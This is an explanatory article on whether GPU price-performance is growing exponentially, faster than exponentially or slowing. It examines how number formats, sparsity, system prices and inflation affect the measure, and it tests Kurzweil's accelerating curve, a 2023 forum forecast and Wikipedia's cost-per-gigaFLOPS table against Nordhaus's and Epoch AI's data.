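# Is GPU price-performance growing exponentially, faster than exponentially, or slowing?

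## What is measured, and what the three shapes mean

GPU price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar buys in graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that began as hardware for drawing video games and now do most of the arithmetic in artificial intelligence. It has risen for as long as GPUs have existed. Whether the rise is exponential, faster than exponential or slowing is disputed, and the answer depends partly on how one defines speed and price.

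Price-performance matters to AI forecasters because it determines how much computing power a given budget buys, and more computing power has made AI systems more capable (Our World in Data, *Scaling up*, 2025). The shape of the curve matters for any long forecast. If one curve keeps doubling every four years and another starts at that pace but accelerates, the second can be fifty times higher after thirty years.

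The growth of total computing power depends on how many chips the world makes and how much buyers spend, as well as on price-performance, so it could accelerate for years while price-performance improved at a steady rate. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year through 2027, with a factor of roughly 1.35 coming from more efficient chips and 1.65 from more chips. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016.

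### One chip, measured several ways

Speed is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point number is stored in a form of scientific notation, with some bits for the digits, others for the exponent and one for the sign. An operation is a single addition or multiplication of two such numbers. A gigaFLOPS is a billion operations per second, and a teraFLOPS is a trillion. Price-performance is a chip's speed divided by its price, in FLOP/s per dollar. Its inverse is the cost of a unit of speed, which can be expressed as the cost per gigaFLOPS.

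Series that begin before GPUs existed often use millions of instructions per second (MIPS) instead, and the choice of unit affects the measured growth rate. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) estimates that since the 1940s, MIPS per dollar has grown tenfold about every five years, and FLOPS per dollar tenfold every 7.7 years.

Floating-point numbers also come in several formats. FP64 uses 64 bits for each number and holds about sixteen significant digits. FP32 holds about seven, FP16 about three and FP8 little more than one. Scientific simulations often need FP64, because small rounding errors build up over billions of steps. Neural networks can work with much less precision, and NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, designed its 2022 H100 chip to switch between FP8 and 16-bit calculations from one layer of a network to the next. A circuit that multiplies numbers with fewer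 bits takes up less of the chip and needs less data from memory, so the same chip can do many more operations per second in the smaller formats.

The H100 performs many more operations per second at lower precision. NVIDIA lists 34 teraFLOPS in FP64, 67 in FP32, 1,979 in FP16 and 3,958 in FP8. An asterisk marks the last two as figures with sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Without sparsity they halve, as the University of Tübingen's *H100* page notes. An unlabeled figure of 1,979 teraFLOPS could therefore be FP16 with sparsity or FP8 without it, and a careless compiler of data could treat the two as comparable.

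Like the speed, the price has no single definite value. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI and its hardware, uses a price of $30,000 for the H100 card in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. But training a large model also requires servers to hold the cards and a network to connect the servers. Cottier and colleagues compared the price of NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers with the price of eight single GPUs, and found ratios of 1.54, 1.69 and 1.66 for three earlier chips. For other chips they use an average of 1.64. They then multiply by 1.23 to include the network, based on an estimate that it makes up 19 per cent of the hardware cost of an H100 cluster. Together the two factors raise the price of a $30,000 card to about $60,500, excluding the building.

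| Number format | Peak speed of the H100 (teraFLOPS) | GigaFLOPS per dollar, card at $30,000 | GigaFLOPS per dollar, system at $60,500 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 34 | 1.1 | 0.56 |
| FP32 | 67 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| FP16, no sparsity | 990 | 33 | 16 |
| FP8, no sparsity | 1,979 | 66 | 33 |
| FP8, with sparsity | 3,958 | 132 | 65 |

The highest figure in the table is about 235 times the lowest, though both are for the same chip in the same year. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, an increase that large would take nearly twenty years.

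The largest jump, from FP32 to FP16, is fifteenfold, and halving the number of bits explains only part of it. The FP16 figure comes from tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, while the FP32 figure comes from the chip's ordinary arithmetic units. Epoch AI partly corrects for differences between formats by multiplying each speed by the number of bits in its format. For the H100, 990 teraFLOPS times 16 and 1,979 times 8 give almost the same total, so a series in this unit does not jump when the industry moves from FP16 to FP8. This correction is a convention, though, and a developer whose model runs just as well in FP8 does get twice as much work out of the chip.

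All these speeds are peak performance, the speed on the specification sheet, which assumes that every arithmetic unit is busy on every clock cycle. Measured performance, the speed a machine reaches on a benchmark program, is lower because real programs spend part of their time waiting for data. The Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight, the world's fastest in 2016, had a peak of 125 petaFLOPS (a petaFLOPS is a thousand teraFLOPS) and reached 93 on Linpack, the FP64 linear-algebra test used to rank supercomputers. Many programs reach a smaller fraction of peak than Linpack does.

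The gap between peak and useful speed can also change over time. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of findings, put annual growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold and in capacity for running AI agents at 4.6-fold. The agent figure comes from an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Neither figure is per dollar, but the difference suggests that FLOP/s alone currently understates what new chips add for running agents.

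The other correction to the price is for inflation. A nominal price is the amount on the invoice, and a constant-dollar price adjusts that amount for the general rise in prices. When the H100's price fell from $30,000 to $26,000, its speed per dollar rose 15 per cent in nominal terms. It rose about 25 per cent over the same years in Epoch AI's constant-dollar series, because a 2023 dollar was worth more than a 2025 dollar. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2024) uses the US consumer price index for the correction because no price index for AI goods was available. The correction captures opportunity cost, meaning the other things the same money could have bought. The consumer price index seems the right choice anyway, since a quality-adjusted index of computer prices would fall as chips improved and cancel the trend the series is meant to show.

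Finally, the measure depends on which chips are counted. A frontier series includes only the best chip at each date. A sales-weighted average includes every chip bought in a period, weighted by the money spent on it. Suppose an old chip offers 1 unit of speed per dollar and a new one offers 2. The frontier jumps from 1 to 2 on launch day. The sales-weighted average reaches 1.25 when a quarter of spending has moved to the new chip, and 2 only when the old one stops selling. In the sales-weighted average, a single jump in the technology therefore looks like a period of rapid growth with a flat stretch on either side.

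### The doubling time

Write P(t) for price-performance at time t. The doubling time at that moment is

T(t) = ln 2 / (d ln P/dt),

where ln is the natural logarithm and d ln P/dt is the proportional growth rate. It is the number of years P would take to double if the current rate held. At a rate of 0.35 a year, for instance, T is 0.69/0.35, or about two years.

On a plot with a logarithmic vertical axis, equal vertical distances represent equal ratios, and the slope of the line is d ln P/dt. A steeper slope means a shorter doubling time. On linear axes, almost any fast growth curves upwards, so a claim of acceleration needs support from a logarithmic plot.

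**Exponential growth** in price-performance has the form P = P₀·2^(t/T). Taking logarithms gives ln P = ln P₀ + (t/T)·ln 2, so the logarithmic plot is a straight line with slope ln 2/T, and the doubling time is always T. If T is 2.5 years, the doubling time given in *Scaling up*, price-performance grows 32 per cent a year, fourfold in five years and sixteenfold in ten.

The formula also shows which choices of measure can affect the shape. Multiplying P by a constant k adds the constant ln k to ln P, which moves the line up or down without changing its slope. Using whole-system prices instead of card prices halves every point in a series, but the doubling time doesn't change as long as the ratio of system price to card price stays near 2, and the three server ratios that Cottier and colleagues found are close together. A factor that changes over time can change the slope. With steady inflation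 of 3 per cent, for example, a nominal doubling time of 2.5 years becomes 2.26 years in constant dollars.

Changing the number format partway through a series distorts the trend far more. If speed per dollar doubles every 2.5 years in any one format, it doubles four times in ten years. But if the series starts with FP32 and ends with FP16 on tensor cores, the switch alone multiplies the measured gain by fifteen. That adds nearly four doublings and shortens the apparent doubling time to about 1.3 years. Cottier and colleagues treat gains from changing format as one-time improvements and exclude them from the growth rate they use. These gains are real, but they cannot continue forever, because a four-bit format has few bits left to remove.

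### Growth faster than exponential

Growth is hyperexponential if its doubling time keeps shortening. Many authors call this "superexponential" instead. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) do so in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, where they ask whether progress in the field was ever really exponential and characterise superexponential growth by its "decreasing doubling times". This definition does not specify how quickly doubling times decrease, and two formulas that satisfy it give very different rates of decrease.

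In a **double exponential**, ln P = a + b·e^(ct), the logarithm of P grows exponentially. The slope of ln P is bc·e^(ct), so the doubling time is T(t) = (ln 2/(bc))·e^(−ct), which shrinks by a fixed percentage each year and never reaches zero. With a = −5, b = 5 and c = 0.0347, for example, P starts at 1, and T starts at four years and halves every twenty years.

The formula for a **hyperbola**, P = K/(t* − t)^α, gives an infinite value at the date t*. The slope is α/(t* − t), so T(t) = ln 2·(t* − t)/α. The doubling time therefore shrinks by a fixed number of months each year and reaches zero at t*. If t* is forty years away, α = 6.93, and K is set so that P again starts at 1, then T starts at four years and falls by a tenth of a year annually.

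| Years elapsed | Exponential: P (doubling time) | Double exponential: P (doubling time) | Hyperbola: P (doubling time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (4 years) | 1 (4 years) | 1 (4 years) |
| 20 | 32 (4 years) | 148 (2 years) | 122 (2 years) |
| 30 | 181 (4 years) | 9,300 (1.4 years) | 14,900 (1 year) |
| 40 | 1,024 (4 years) | 3.3 million (1 year) | infinite (0) |

On the logarithmic plot, both accelerating curves bend upwards. The double exponential keeps getting steeper but has a finite value at every date, while the hyperbola steepens until it is vertical at t*. No physical quantity can follow a hyperbola all the way to t*, so any hyperbola fitted to chip prices must break down before then.

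After twenty years, the two accelerating curves in the table have the same doubling time and differ by only a fifth in level, well within the disagreement between reasonable ways of measuring one chip. Twenty years after that, one of them is infinite. Evidence that growth has been faster than exponential is therefore far from enough to identify a particular curve, which a forecast requires.

### Two claims that pass for slowing

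"GPU progress is slowing" may mean either of two things. In a **step down**, the doubling time lengthens once and then stays constant, so growth continues as a slower exponential. The logarithmic plot shows two straight lines, the second less steep than the first. In **continuous slowing**, the doubling time is still getting longer, and the plot shows a curve that keeps flattening.

The standard case of continuous slowing is the upper part of an S-curve, where growth levels off at a ceiling. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, P approaches a ceiling C and T(t) = T₀/(1 − P/C), where T₀ is the doubling time far below the ceiling. If T₀ is two years and C is 1,000 times the starting level, the doubling time is 2.2 years when P reaches 100 times the starting level, four years at 500 times, 20 years at 900 times and 200 years at 990 times. The whole climb is about ten doublings, and T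 rises only from 2 years to 2.3 over the first seven. On a logarithmic plot, most of the climb is almost impossible to tell from a straight line, so a long straight record is poor evidence that there is no ceiling ahead.

Continuous slowing does not require a ceiling, however. If the doubling time is four years now and lengthens by 0.4 years annually, P grows 3.3-fold in ten years and 11-fold in thirty, and keeps rising without limit. If growth has instead stepped down to a steady four-year doubling time, P grows 5.7-fold in ten years and 181-fold in thirty. A forecaster told only that growth "has slowed" cannot tell which case applies, and over a few decades the difference between them matters more than the size of the original drop.

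AI Impacts' findings show this ambiguity in real data. Its overview estimates that computing power per dollar grew tenfold every four years over the quarter-century to 2015, a doubling time of 1.2 years. In the last six to eight years of that period, growth slowed to tenfold every 10 to 16 years, a doubling time of between 3 and 4.8 years. Yet in data from about 2011 to 2017, AI Impacts found "no particular sign of slowing". These findings can both be true if growth dropped once to a slower exponential rate and then held steady. But the faster rate comes from several compilers' series in FLOPS and MIPS, while the slower one comes from peak FP32 speeds and a processor benchmark called Passmark, so part of the drop may be due to the change in measures. Six years at the slower rate also cover only one to two doublings, which is limited evidence for ruling out a gradual slowdown.

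Short records are also hard to interpret because chips arrive in generations. If a new chip doubles price-performance every two years and nothing changes in between, the frontier rises in steps. A 2.2-year window that includes two launches yields a doubling time of 1.1 years, while a 1.8-year window between launches yields no growth. Comparing the two windows can suggest a dramatic acceleration or slowdown, depending on which came first, even though the underlying pace never changed.

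### Moore's law

Moore's law, the best-known exponential trend in computing, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, described the trend in 1965, and Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) stresses that it is not a law of nature. Moore's law does not cover speed or price, though people often invoke it as if it governed the price of computing.

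Price-performance is P = N·s/p, where N is the number of transistors on the chip, s is the average FLOP/s per transistor and p is the chip's price. The growth rate of P is therefore the growth rate of N, plus that of s, minus that of p. If N doubles every two years, as in Moore's law, while s stays constant and chip prices rise 15 per cent a year, price-performance doubles only every 3.4 years.

The H100 shows how far s and p can change while the transistor count stays fixed. Its 80 billion transistors deliver 34 teraFLOPS in FP64 and 1,979 in FP8, a 58-fold difference in s. Its nominal price-performance rose 15 per cent between 2023 and 2025 with no added transistors. To compare GPU price-performance with Moore's law, Epoch AI had to assume that FLOP/s doubles along with transistor density, and it offered the comparison only as a rough guide. It gave the same caution about Huang's law, a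 claim about GPU speed that also leaves out price. A slowdown in transistor counts would remove one source of growth in price-performance, but designers could make up for it, at least for a while, with shorter number formats, or sellers with lower margins.

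## The century-long plot and the case for hyperexponential growth

The case for hyperexponential growth rests largely on plots that begin around 1900, long before the first GPU. In an early example, *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec plotted MIPS per $1,000 of computer for 150 machines dating from 1900 to 1997. The points bend upwards on his logarithmic axis. According to Moravec, a thousandfold gain had once taken 20 years and now took 10, so the doubling time had fallen from two years to one.

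The best-known version is by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he plotted instructions per second per $1,000, in constant dollars, on a logarithmic scale for 49 "famous calculators and computers" of the twentieth century (Kurzweil, 2001). The machines used mechanical parts, then electrical relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and finally integrated circuits. To his surprise, the points formed a curve. By his reading, speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.

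Kurzweil plotted famous machines, which is an odd way to select data. Machines often become famous because they were unusually fast or cheap for their date, so the points probably lie near the frontier. But Kurzweil chose the machines himself, and they average only one for every two years.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil gave an equation for the data. With S for calculations per second per $1,000, it reads

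log₁₀ S = 6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00.

The curve is a double exponential. In 1900 it gives 10⁻⁵ calculations per second for $1,000, or roughly one a day. The doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950, 1.2 in 2000 and 0.91 in 2023. Kurzweil used the curve to predict that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate of the capacity of a human brain, around 2023.

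### Why a chain of S-curves might accelerate

*Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a critique of long-range technology forecasting, describes Kurzweil's view that each technology levels off in an S-curve and the succession of technologies determines the overall shape of growth. In his account, transistors took over when vacuum tubes reached their limits, and something else will take over when transistors stop shrinking. He expected the shrinking to end by 2019.

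However, a succession of S-curves can have any overall shape. If every technology brings a thousandfold gain and lasts 20 years, the long-run plot is a straight line with a doubling time of two years. The line bends upwards only if successive technologies arrive at shorter intervals or bring larger gains. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) similarly treats S-curves as short segments of a longer record, but concludes that the long record is a plain exponential.

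To fill the gap, Kurzweil also claims that the time between such shifts halves every decade. The history of computing does not fit this claim well. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) dated the stages of computing from the machines in his data. Relays begin in 1939, vacuum tubes in 1942, transistors in 1956 and microprocessors in 1971. More than fifty years later, nothing has replaced the microprocessor. Counting the GPU as a new technology would shorten the last interval, but a GPU is also an integrated circuit made of transistors. If a change of design were enough to start a new stage, one could choose the stages to fit the claim.

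Kurzweil also offers a mathematical model, in which the power of computers and the knowledge of how to build them feed each other. Let V be computing power per unit cost and W the stock of knowledge. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V.

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is plain exponential growth. He then adds the resources that society devotes to computing, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially too, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now accumulates at the rate c₂NV, and the solution is a double exponential:

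W = W₀·exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)·e^(c₄t)].

All of the acceleration comes from N. If resources stopped growing, the model would return to a plain exponential. This seems to conflict with a popular defence of the plot. The investor Steve Jurvetson claims in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) that the pace of innovation is "exogenous to the economy", because neither the Great Depression nor the world wars changed the long-run trend. If he is right, it is hard to see how growing resources could cause the acceleration.

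The model also fits Kurzweil's own equation poorly. The doubling time shrinks at the rate c₄, the growth rate of resources, in the model, but by only 1.2 per cent a year in the fitted equation. The US economy grew by about 3 per cent a year over the twentieth century, and spending on computers grew faster, so the model predicts much more acceleration than Kurzweil found.

A bigger difficulty is that, if knowledge accumulates in proportion to N·W^a, Kurzweil's double exponential requires a to be exactly 1. If a is greater than 1, the model reaches infinity at a finite date, an outcome Kurzweil sets aside because resources are finite. If a is even slightly below 1, because each discovery makes the next one a little harder, growth settles into a plain exponential at the rate c₄/(1 − a). With a = 0.9 and resources growing 5 per cent a year, price-performance would eventually double every 1.4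 years and accelerate no further. Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative, arguing that separate innovations multiply one another's effects, but he offers no measurement of a.

### The 2023 argument and its critics

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 post on the internet forum LessWrong, adds one recent point to Kurzweil's chart, AMD's RX 7600 gaming card, which offers 21.4 teraFLOPS in FP32 for $269.99. The post then fits a double exponential to the FLOP/s that $1,000 buys over time. The fit has a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023, close to the 0.91 that Kurzweil's equation gives. The post projects that by 2030 price-performance would rise about 1,000-fold on the accelerating curve and about 10-fold on an ordinary exponential.

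The figure of 1,000 does not follow from the fit. Doubling every 0.93 years for seven years gives a factor of 184, or about 230 if the doubling time also shrinks as fast as it does in Kurzweil's equation. A thousandfold gain requires an average doubling time of 0.70 years. The author explained in the comments that the number came from looking at the plot, and that anything below a hundredfold seemed unlikely. Using the fit, the two forecasts still differ by a factor of about 20, which is a very large disagreement for a seven-year forecast.

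The argument has four steps:

1. Price-performance has followed one accelerating curve for 123 years, and the hardware of 2023 is still on it.
2. Recent estimates of two to three years for the doubling time cover only the GPU era, and GPUs are on an S-curve of their own.
3. A new technology may bring growth back to the long curve, as new technologies have before.
4. Forecasters should therefore take the accelerating curve seriously. At any point in the past century, an exponential forecast for the next decade would have been too low.

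The post supports its claim that hardware was still on the curve with one card and an assurance that the points between 1995 and 2023 are "essentially on-trend". When a reader asked to see the fit, the author replied that it was an "eyeballed curve fit to Kurzweil's own curve". The doubling time of 0.93 years was therefore estimated by eye from an existing curve, with no measure of error.

A stricter check is to compare GPUs with Kurzweil's published equation, which gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023. The RX 7600 delivers 8 × 10¹³ per $1,000, which is 135 times less. The equation reaches that level in 2016, so the card was about seven years late. Some of the shortfall may come from counting FP32 operations where Kurzweil counted calculations, and correcting for inflation since 2005 would shrink it by a factor of about 1.6. Even the most generous figure in the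 thread, for a gaming card running FP8 with sparsity, is 13 times too low. On a plot that covers 21 powers of ten, a factor of 135 takes up only a tenth of the height, so it is easy to overlook.

Number formats caused a separate problem. The author later added a table of chips to the post:

| Chip | Format as labelled | TeraFLOPS | Price | TeraFLOPS per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA RTX 4090 | FP8 | 82.58 | $1,600 | 52 |
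| AMD RX 7600 | FP8 | 21.5 | $270 | 80 |
| Google TPU v5e | INT8 (8-bit integers) | 393 | $4,730 (estimate) | 83 |
| NVIDIA H100 | FP16 | 1,979 | $30,603 | 65 |
| NVIDIA H100 | FP8 | 3,958 | $30,603 | 129 |

The table mislabels the speeds of the two gaming cards, which are for ordinary FP32 arithmetic, as the post's own description of the RX 7600 confirms. A commenter put the RTX 4090's true FP8 speed at 661 teraFLOPS, or 1,321 with sparsity, which is 8 to 16 times the figure in the table. The H100's speeds already include sparsity. In the table, the H100 gives 1.6 times as much performance per dollar as the RX 7600, but when both are measured in FP32, the RX 7600 gives 36 times as much as the H100. The mistake barely affects the century-long plot, which uses the correct FP32 speed for the RX 7600. It does matter for claims about which chips are now pulling ahead, and the author had used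 the TPU, Google's AI chip, to argue that a successor to the GPU was already overtaking it.

The argument depends heavily on that successor. The author is right that a short, recent record covers a single technology. But if GPUs are on an S-curve and about to flatten, the forecast for the next few years should be slower than exponential unless a replacement arrives in time. To affect price-performance by 2030, the replacement would have to be in mass production within a few years of the post. Commenters suggested optical computing and spintronics, which stores information in the spin of electrons. The author named no candidate beyond the TPU and conceded that the trend might prove to have ended in 2023.

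Several commenters doubted that chips could improve so quickly, because transistors cannot be smaller than atoms and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. A former chip designer thought growth was already somewhat slower than exponential, because the intervals between hundredfold gains in Wikipedia's cost table were getting longer. The author replied that a limit on speed would not necessarily limit price-performance, since mass production and competition could make chips much cheaper even if they got no faster.

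The reply is valid, but it cannot account for a thousandfold gain. If cards become ten times faster by 2030, a $270 card would still have to sell for $2.70, and that price would have to cover the chip, memory, circuit board and fan. One commenter cited reports that profit margin made up 80 to 90 per cent of the price of NVIDIA's data-centre chips, so prices could fall up to tenfold if competition removed it. That would be a one-time gain of about three doublings, and the forecast requires ten. The former chip designer also pointed out that the card on the plot comes from AMD, which earned an operating income of about $0.4 billion on $23 billion of revenue in 2023 and had little margin to give up.

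### Growth by decade

One reader asked how the model would perform in a backtest, which compares forecasts made from earlier data with what followed. The post does not include one, but Nordhaus's work makes a rough backtest possible.

Nordhaus assembled prices and speeds for 253 devices, the earliest being pencil and paper. His unit of computing power is a person who, calculating by hand, adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. He measured early machines by how long they took to add. For machines from the Second World War to about 1975, he used a formula that also includes memory and input speed, and for later ones he used benchmark programs. Linking different measures over a trillionfold range could easily let errors accumulate, so he checked the result by having a modern Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. In this test,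 the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, very close to the 410 billion his linked index gave.

He then estimated how fast the inflation-adjusted price of computing power fell in each decade. The table shows his rates as doubling times, next to the doubling times that Kurzweil's equation gives for the middle of each period.

| Period | Fall in price per year (logarithmic rate) | Doubling time, Nordhaus | Doubling time, Kurzweil's equation |
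|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century | 4.1 years in 1900, 2.4 in 1945 |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.93 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

Growth was certainly faster after 1945 than before, but the doubling time then lengthened for forty years, dropped suddenly and lengthened a little again. Nordhaus's statistical tests support two accelerations, one in the mid-1940s and one around 1985. The evidence for the slowdowns is weaker. The one after 1975 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Nordhaus could not explain it. The 2023 post gives a current doubling time of 0.93 years, the same as the table gives for 1985 to 1995. If growth had kept accelerating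 since then, the doubling time should have been well below that by 2023.

The same figures contradict the post's claim that exponential forecasts always come out too low. Suppose forecasters in 1955, 1965, 1975, 1985 and 1995 had each extended the previous decade's growth rate for another ten years. Four of them would have forecast too much growth, by factors of between 1.3 and 4.4, while the 1985 forecaster would have forecast too little, by a factor of about 190. The post is right, however, that a jump can make a plain exponential forecast badly wrong.

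Moravec and Kurzweil published their plots at the end of the fastest twenty years in this record. The computer scientist Jim Gray also wrote in *What Next?* in 1999 that progress "seems to be accelerating". All three described the recent past correctly, but a plot that ended in 1985 would have looked quite different.

Kurzweil and Nordhaus disagree most about the years before the Second World War. In Kurzweil's equation, price-performance rises about 6,000-fold from 1900 to 1940. In an earlier version of his study, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), Nordhaus estimated that it rose perhaps tenfold over the whole century before the war. Part of the difference may come from the definition of cost, since Nordhaus includes the cost of running a machine as well as buying it. He also warned of large errors in his early data, which covered 32 technologies from before 1940, only 12 of them with figures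 he considered reasonably reliable. The century looks like one smooth bend with Kurzweil's early figures, but with Nordhaus's it looks like a flat line that turns sharply upwards in 1944, followed by sixty years of fast but uneven growth.

### Tests of the curve itself

Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, in *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (2006), collected a more systematic set of data. Their six series cover the storage, transmission and processing of information, each measured by performance and by performance per unit of cost. The computing data include machines from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series and concluded that all six were roughly exponential.

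Nagy and colleagues analysed the same data five years later and came to the opposite conclusion. They kept only the record-breaking points, as Koh and Magee had done, which makes each series a frontier series. The straight-line method assumes that the trend is linear on a logarithmic plot and that the error at one date has nothing to do with the error at the next. Nagy and colleagues found that the data violated both assumptions. In their own model, errors close together in time can be correlated, and the trend has the form

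y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ),

where y is performance and λ determines the shape. As λ approaches zero the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. When λ is negative it is a hyperbola, with a doubling time that falls by 0.693·|λ| years every year. A positive λ means growth slower than exponential. In all six series, λ was negative by a statistically significant amount.

This is the best statistical evidence that long-run growth has been faster than exponential, but it does not show that growth was still accelerating at the end of the record. Nagy and colleagues also fitted Kurzweil's double exponential and a piecewise exponential, two straight lines on the logarithmic plot that meet at a date estimated from the data. They compared the curves using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The piecewise exponential scored better than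 the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. The differences were too small to identify the best curve, but the plain exponential scored worse than both the hyperbola and the piecewise exponential.

For a forecaster, choosing among the remaining models matters far more than rejecting the plain exponential. If two straight lines describe the trend correctly, growth accelerated once, decades ago, and has been exponential ever since. A forecast for 2030 should then extend the second line and ignore everything before the break. Nagy and colleagues did not favour that model because they thought it clumsy to assume one change of trend with no reason to rule out more, and they expected it to predict poorly. They were just as cautious about their own hyperbola, and found the dates at which it would reach infinity too uncertain to be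 meaningful.

An appendix to their paper derives the formula from assumptions about how innovations break records. An innovation can occur only once the last of many requirements is in place, and the statistics of such waiting times lead to the equation above. The derivation allows λ to be negative, zero or positive, so the support for acceleration comes only from the data, which predate the spread of GPUs into general computing.

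### The fit against later data

More recent evidence points to slower growth. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, accounted for new types of chip and cloud computing, and found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s. That slowdown began before the post appeared, so the post's author could in principle have seen it, and a fairer test would use what happened afterwards.

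If the doubling time was 0.93 years in 2023 and kept shrinking, price-performance should have risen at least 7.8-fold in the next 2.75 years. Epoch AI estimates that, after inflation, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² in the last quarter of 2025, a 2.5-fold gain over the same length of time. A trend fitted to all twelve quarters gives growth of 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. A doubling time of 0.93 years is equivalent to 111 per cent a year. Even growth of 66 per cent a year would have produced only a fourfold gain.

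The two measures differ in ways that could explain some of the gap. The century-long plot shows selected machines, mostly good ones for their time, priced as whole machines or retail cards. Epoch AI's series is a sales-weighted average for data-centre chips, during a boom in which NVIDIA could charge high margins. An average lags behind the frontier, but growth from NVIDIA's H100 in early 2023 to its GB300 at the end of 2025 was only slightly faster than the average, with performance per dollar rising by a factor of 2.9.

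The fit looks much better when the same H100 is compared with Google's TPU v6e, which gives a 7.4-fold gain, almost the required amount. But Epoch AI prices the H100 at what customers pay NVIDIA, and the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Part of the apparent gain therefore comes from leaving out NVIDIA's margin, which Google could already avoid in 2023 by using its own chips.

The later data are strong evidence against a doubling time of 0.93 years for the hardware that AI developers buy. They are weaker evidence about gaming cards measured in FP32, which the post uses for the newest point on the plot. To match the fit on that measure, a $270 card would have to reach about 167 teraFLOPS within 2.75 years, two and a half times the FP32 speed of an H100.

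Less than three years of data also cannot refute a curve drawn over 123 years. The points on the old plots scatter so widely that a threefold shortfall would hardly be visible. A defender can say that GPUs are flattening as expected and that the next technology has yet to arrive. The long-run theory could then still be right, but it would not support the forecast, because a theory that allows pauses of unknown length gives no particular figure for 2030. After a 2.5-fold gain by the end of 2025, the average purchase would have to improve another 400-fold in just over four years to reach 1,000-fold, doubling about every six months. If it kept growing at 49 per cent a year, the gain over the full seven years would be 16-fold, much closer to the 10-fold forecast that the post's author considered too low.

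## Wikipedia's table of cost per gigaFLOPS, 1945 to 2025

The former chip designer who doubted the 2023 forecast took his main evidence from a table in Wikipedia's article on FLOPS. The table now lists the cost of a gigaFLOPS on 22 machines, from ENIAC, a room-sized vacuum-tube computer of 1945, to a 2025 gaming card.

By his count, price-performance rose more than a hundredfold in the six years from 1997 to 2003. The next hundredfold gain took nine years, to 2012. The most recent took eleven years and ended with the RX 7600, the card that *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* had added to Kurzweil's plot. These lengthening intervals would mean that growth is slowing.

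### Checking the three gains

According to the table, a gigaFLOPS cost $30,000 in 1997, $83.86 in August 2003, $0.75 in August 2012 and $0.0123 in March 2025. The calculation below uses these prices and three earlier ones, first in nominal dollars and then in the table's 2025 dollars.

| Period | Gain, nominal | Doubling time, nominal | Gain, 2025 dollars | Doubling time, 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
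| 1945–1964 | 550-fold | 2.1 years | 948-fold | 1.9 years |
| 1964–1984 | 123-fold | 2.9 years | 411-fold | 2.3 years |
| 1984–1997 | 625-fold | 1.4 years | 966-fold | 1.3 years |
| 1997–August 2003 | 358-fold | 0.75 years | 409-fold | 0.7 years |
| August 2003–August 2012 | 112-fold | 1.3 years | 140-fold | 1.3 years |
| August 2012–March 2025 | 61-fold | 2.1 years | 85-fold | 2.0 years |

Only the gain from 2003 to 2012 was close to a hundredfold. In 2023, the RX 7600 cost about 1.26 cents per gigaFLOPS, a sixtieth of the 2012 price. The price had therefore not fallen a hundredfold in those eleven years, and it still had not by March 2025.

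These errors make the slowdown in the table look milder than it is. In nominal dollars, a hundredfold gain takes five years at the 1997 to 2003 rate, nine at the 2003 to 2012 rate, and fourteen at the rate since 2012. In constant dollars, it takes five, eight and thirteen years.

The current table omits the RX 7600. AMD's RX 9070 XT, the card in the March 2025 row, came out almost two years after the RX 7600 but is less than 3 per cent cheaper per gigaFLOPS before adjusting for inflation. If the table included the RX 7600, it would show nearly all the progress since 2012 occurring before mid-2023.

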